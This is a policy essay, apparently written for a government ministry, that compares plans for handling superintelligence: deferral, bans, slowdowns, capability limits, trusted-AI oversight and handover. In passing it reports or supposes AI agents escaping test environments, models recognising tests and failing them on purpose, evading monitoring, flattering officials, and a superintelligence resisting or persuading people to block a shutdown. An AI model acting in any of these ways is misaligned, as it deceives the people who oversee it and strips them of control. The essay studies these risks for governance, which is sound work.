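In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for. On this view, a superintelligence that doesn't do what people intend will take over, so the ministry's income insurance won't matter, while one that does can design better insurance than the ministry could. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this reasoning. For example, searching for new drugs by hand only helps people until AI can search much faster.

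They would defer a problem only if it would not arrive before the AI that could solve it, and if no opportunity to deal with it would disappear in the meantime.

| Problem | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, or technology that reshapes people's preferences | Mostly, because it will probably arrive late |
| People who use AI to seize a country or a company | No, because less advanced AI may be enough |
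| AI persuasion that damages public debate | No, because it may arrive before AI that can help to govern it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No, because countries are setting precedents now, and the last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
| New institutions and well-trained officials | No, because people need years to build and train them |
| A deal between rivals to share power | No, because the winner will have no reason to agree once the race is over |

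The seizure of power shows why the order matters. An AI system that takes over by itself has to start with nothing, but one that helps a president or a chief executive starts with an army or a company, so a human takeover could come first. Nobody could then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the people who took over would control it.

The ministry can also affect how much help it gets, and when. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the best models available to the public. If this is still true in an emergency, the government will have worse advice than its citizens. An AI system that flatters ministers could also make their decisions worse, however clever it is.

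MacAskill and Moorhouse's test barely covers successors, though. If the ministry puts off a problem until 2035, it will go to a system perhaps ten generations after the one that people judged trustworthy, and traits can change between generations. It seems wise to defer only the problems that people could take back from AI. A government can restart a drug programme if AI runs it badly, but it may never get another chance to decide who is allowed to give orders to a superintelligence.

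### Not building it

The argument against building superintelligence at all is set out in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). It has five steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough.

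MIRI supports the first step by comparing computers with brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and within three days could beat every human. A system that can redesign itself could improve faster still. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

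Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computers that support it and on research into better algorithms. They have good reason to include research, because better algorithms would let a secret project manage with fewer computers.

Nobody would build successors under this plan, so its main strength is that it does not rely on them behaving well. Governments would have to stop everyone from building them, and keep doing so.

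The third step is the hardest to judge. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project supports it to some extent, because the model had been through alignment training and still took an action that it said would harm a real person. But Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its task, and AI agents have repaired known faults in other models. This evidence shows that developers can't be sure what goals they have instilled, but not that those goals will almost certainly be lethal. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years. MIRI quotes this alongside another remark in which he put the existential threat above 50%.

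A ban could be right even at the lower figure, but it would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million deaths that could have been prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would have to believe that ten more years would remove over a third of the danger. Anyone who shares MIRI's view will find that easy to believe, and counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger. But if nobody learns how to build superintelligence safely in those ten years, the world will face the same danger when they end.

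If the ban fails because one country cheats, the countries that obeyed will face the first superintelligence with less experience of advanced AI than they would have had without the ban. A ministry that supports a ban therefore still needs its other defences.

### Slowing down and checking each step

In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues also expect people to lose control if the race continues, but they would delay superintelligence rather than forbid it. Their proposal, Plan A, is written as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders and lets governments see what everyone is doing. The countries also deliberately make themselves vulnerable to what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction,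 so any country that breaks the deal risks losing its computers.

Larsen and colleagues wrote Plan A as a story because they think most AI policies look worse once somebody describes in detail how they would succeed. The ministry could test its own plans in this way. Anyone who writes "the government then orders a halt" soon has to work out who gives the order, who refuses, and how the supplier's lawyers respond. Larsen and colleagues present Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast, and even in their story it succeeds imperfectly and only just in time.

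The plan works only if each new system changes little enough for people to check it before they allow the next. Eleven years allow 22 six-month checks, but in the fastest case of self-accelerating research, software doubled ten times in under twelve weeks. Rival companies might notice what the checks miss, but companies that publish everything may also adopt the same methods, so their systems could share the same fault. The deal could also collapse after years of building computers, which is the weakness Forethought identified.

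#### Limits on capability

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested a less demanding arrangement in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should empower people, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Later ones could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

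Altman and Brockman want shared rules because without them, careful companies fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and they say the pause had "a real competitive cost". But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. A limit would forbid companies from going below a certain loss until their safeguards were good enough. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes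 that perplexity has continued to track progress while many tests have become obsolete.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks.

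Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. Four OpenAI models' scores on a combined measure of capability show how much this omission matters. The scores come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, and from Lorica.

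| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the others | 137 |

A limit just below the loss of the first three models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also points out that companies could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. If a limit covered only the first stage, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises in reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

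He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly but are harder to trust, because models increasingly recognise tests and a developer can make a model fail one on purpose. The effect on research matters most for successors, because even a model of modest ability could start the process of AI building better AI. Measuring this effect may be urgent. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed using perplexity, thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A company could use a pause to find such methods and then pass the next threshold very quickly.

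Even if the measurements fail, the companies have promised to go no further until they show that they can monitor their models. That promise is useful only if someone outside the company can test whether the company has kept it.

### Letting trusted AI oversee its successors

Some researchers doubt that people can keep checking at any speed. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, organisations that refuse to leave decisions to it will become less competitive. It also argues that people won't be able to control AI systems once they are capable enough. On this view, the remaining choice is which AI to trust and when. Trusted systems would do nearly all the work of developing more capable successors that are still aligned. They would also manage other risks and make strategic decisions.

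Redwood Research thinks it safest to do this with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. This makes sense because people can examine a weaker system more thoroughly and it is less able to deceive them. In the best case, people would choose carefully once, and the system they chose would protect their values better than they could. It would read every line of its successor's code and have its own reasons to want a successor with the same goals.

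These plans depend on the choice of the first system to trust. That system can pass its faults as well as its virtues to its successors, and because of the Löbian obstacle it can't prove that its own reasoning is sound. Its advice about which successor to build is also extremely hard to check. People might never discover that the advice was bad, whereas a hospital finds out fairly soon if AI gives bad advice about antibiotics.

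If people have chosen wrongly, they may be unable to correct the mistake, because they will have given up the authority to do so and, after a few years, the skill. A government could keep more of both by delegating the work for a fixed period while its own staff continued to repeat some of it. That would make the AI slower and more expensive to use, and Redwood Research expects organisations to give in to the pressure to avoid such delays and costs.

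#### Whether the companies have another plan

The final stage of this process is handover, the transfer of decisive authority over society's future from people to AI systems. Handover became a public controversy in late November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems.

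Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei also said recursive self-improvement might need limits, and that Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had warned against handing control to AI too.

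Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He cites one estimate, by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support handover, but this doesn't show what any company will do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

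Mowshowitz complains instead that the companies oppose handover but have no other plan. The only alternative he knows of that is less dangerous than handover is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this won't happen on the present path. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

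Mowshowitz seems right that rejecting handover is not a plan. Barak's proposal might become a plan if companies could agree on limits and measure them, so it faces the difficulties that Kaplan described. The two sides also use the word "handover" differently. Letting an AI system write code gives it some decision-making power, but an engineer can take that power back the same day. The ministry should ask which decisions a company could still take back from an AI system, and how long that would take.

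Governments can learn more from companies' actions than from their leaders' stated aims. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, wants companies to tell governments how much of their research AI now does. These reports could reveal that a company is gradually handing its research over to AI without having announced it.

### Strengthening society without drastic controls

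Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will do lasting damage if they treat AI as an emergency. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe three features that make a government measure extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, it burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification needs to be.

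A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have at least the first two, and a president who imposed it by emergency order would add the third. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, although bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. They ask supporters of drastic measures how far they would go, for example whether they would restrict AI researchers' movement between countries.

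Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences where harm occurs. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, for instance, still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, even if an AI system has explained how to do it. Governments can already screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which will help even if the attacker never uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's position is less extreme than it can sound, since they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well.

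Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about people who misuse AI. For the same approach to work against a superintelligence that builds further AGI, its successors would have to reach the world slowly enough for institutions to respond, and defenders would need AI nearly as good as the most dangerous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months, but the faster research moves, the further behind a six-month delay leaves a rival. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the rival is behind by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

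If the assumption is false, a country that followed their advice will have stronger hospitals and power stations, but may have no agreement and no tested way to halt AI. Those defences would still limit the damage from criminals and accidents, but would do little against a system that could defeat all of them together.

### Verifying a halt

A government that wants to slow or ban superintelligence has to know whether others are complying. Large data centres are fairly easy for inspectors to find because they use so much electricity. Checking compliance becomes harder if research continues. If training a forbidden system needed 100,000 chips, and better methods cut this by two-thirds every year, after five years it would need about 400, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. This is the best argument for including research in a ban, but inspecting research means watching what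 scientists write and say.

Inspectors also can't tell what chips are doing just by looking at them. A data centre that runs medical software could switch to training, and a company could use reinforcement learning to improve an existing model without starting a conspicuous new project. An agreement would need inspectors inside the buildings, or some trustworthy way to record what the chips have done.

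An attempt to halt a superintelligence that was already running and resisted being stopped would probably fail, for the same reason that an amateur can expect to lose to Stockfish at chess. The government might cut the power to every known data centre, but that would work only if no copies existed elsewhere and the system hadn't already persuaded somebody to prevent the shutdown. One adviser thought the ministry's halt-ready plan was worthwhile only if the halt had more than a 51% chance of working. Nobody could honestly give it those odds after superintelligence arrives, so the halt has to come earlier.

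MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI having automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic measures something slightly different, the share of its research that Claude leads. If that share kept rising as it did between February and August 2026, it would reach 50% around February 2027. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would come far too late for a trigger reached that soon.

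### Rivals who continue

Each country has a reason to cheat, since whoever builds superintelligence first may gain an enormous advantage. But if racing might kill everyone, it is less worthwhile than that advantage suggests.

Suppose two countries are in a race that each has an even chance of winning, the winner takes all the benefits, and p is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each country's expected share of the benefits from racing is 0.5 × (1 − p). An agreement that avoids the catastrophe and guarantees each country 40% of the benefits is better than racing when p is above 0.2. A country that dislikes gambling would sign at a lower p, because 40% of such a large gain could satisfy nearly everything it wants.

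Officials who think the risk is 5% will still prefer to race, so whether a treaty is possible depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. A deal also gets harder to reach over time. If one country pulls ahead and its chance of winning rises to 90%, it would want to keep racing unless the risk was above about 56%. Even after signing a deal, the winner would need reasons to honour it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making the winner's promises credible is very difficult, though they think AI might help.

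Companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's pause shows that one company can stop for a while by itself, but Larsen and colleagues don't expect any company to have enough of a lead to stop for long.

### Who ends up in charge

A superintelligence that does exactly what its owners ask creates a different danger. Larsen and colleagues expect that, without a deal, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The systems would offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

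Every plan affects how concentrated power becomes. Plan A spreads the technology among dozens of companies in several countries. A ban prevents the concentration of power that superintelligence would cause, but gives inspectors and security agencies great power. Handover might prevent a human dictatorship by making AI the permanent ruler. Kapoor and Narayanan would avoid new emergency powers, which lowers the risk from governments but does nothing to restrain a company that gets far ahead.

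Societies have to put some protections in place before anyone knows who will hold power. Almost everyone in a country can agree today that no small group should be able to use AI to seize the government, but that agreement will weaken once particular people see that they could be that group. A law could require several independent officials to approve any major instruction to a government's most capable systems, and developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the difficult case of an AI system that must obey both the American constitution and the president when the two conflict. Somebody has to decide what the system should do, and the system's successors have to follow that decision.

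### Consent and the Manchester Compact

Handover is extremely unpopular with the public, according to Williams. Amodei says AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", but it isn't obvious what process could authorise a permanent handover. Voters can remove a bad government after a few years, but neither they nor later generations could reverse this decision. AI might also have helped persuade them to vote for it. A fair vote would at least need time for debate, a real alternative, and some part of the decision that people could undo.

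The other plans need consent too. Under a ban, sick people would have to go without treatments that AI might have found. A deal between the United States and China would bind the whole world in practice, although the two countries have only about a fifth of its people.

Britain has proposed a wider forum, the G20 group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary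 committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham wants international principles first.

The G20 includes the United States and China, along with countries that a bilateral deal would leave out. A promise that humans will always keep control would also explicitly rule out handover. But an inspector couldn't tell from principles alone when to stop a training run, and "control" could mean anything from approving each successor to owning the company that builds it. The compact would be much stronger with a measurable limit and an agreed response to a breach. The 2027 date is also a problem, because Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to major advances in training that same year. Britain could pass its own reporting law without waiting for the rest of the G20 to agree.

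### What is left of the ministry's plan

The ministry can't choose among these plans for the whole world, but it can find out which of its own measures would still be useful. Some would only give people more time, and their value depends on how people use that time. In a post on AI policy, OpenAI describes a limited "defenders window" for strengthening important systems and a similar window for governments to establish lasting safeguards.

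The table assumes that a superintelligence is designing new AGI systems, and that nobody can confirm that they will accept correction.

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Income insurance and provisional payments | Keep their value | People need money whatever replaced their work, though the government must still be able to raise it |
| Staff who can work without AI, and stores of food and medicine | Keep their value | They make it bearable to switch AI off, and help after any disaster that people survive |
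| Inspection of large computers | Keeps its value | Governments need it to enforce any limit, though small projects become harder to find |
| Laws on who may give AI orders | Keep their value if they come early | Whoever controls a superintelligence could block them later |
| A tested means of halting development | Buys time | It probably works only before the system can get round it |
| Repairs to software | Buy time | They close known ways in, but a stronger system may find others |
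| Restricted access to new models | Buys time | It delays criminals but doesn't stop a system inside its developer's own data centre |
| Keeping an old, tested version | Buys time | An agency can avoid untested successors until attackers learn to exploit the old one |
| Testing each new version | Buys time | It catches familiar faults while versions arrive slowly enough |
| AI auditors | Buy time | They help if their faults differ from those of the system they check |
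| Human approval of every decision | Fails | People end up approving what they can't assess |
| Permissions that software enforces | Fail | The system may be able to break into that software |
| The AI system's own assurance that its successor is safe | Fails | It may share the successor's faults |
| Fines and compensation | Fail against irreversible harm | They come afterwards, when there may be nobody to pay or collect them |
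| Learning from incidents | Fails against irreversible harm | People would have no second chance to apply the lesson |
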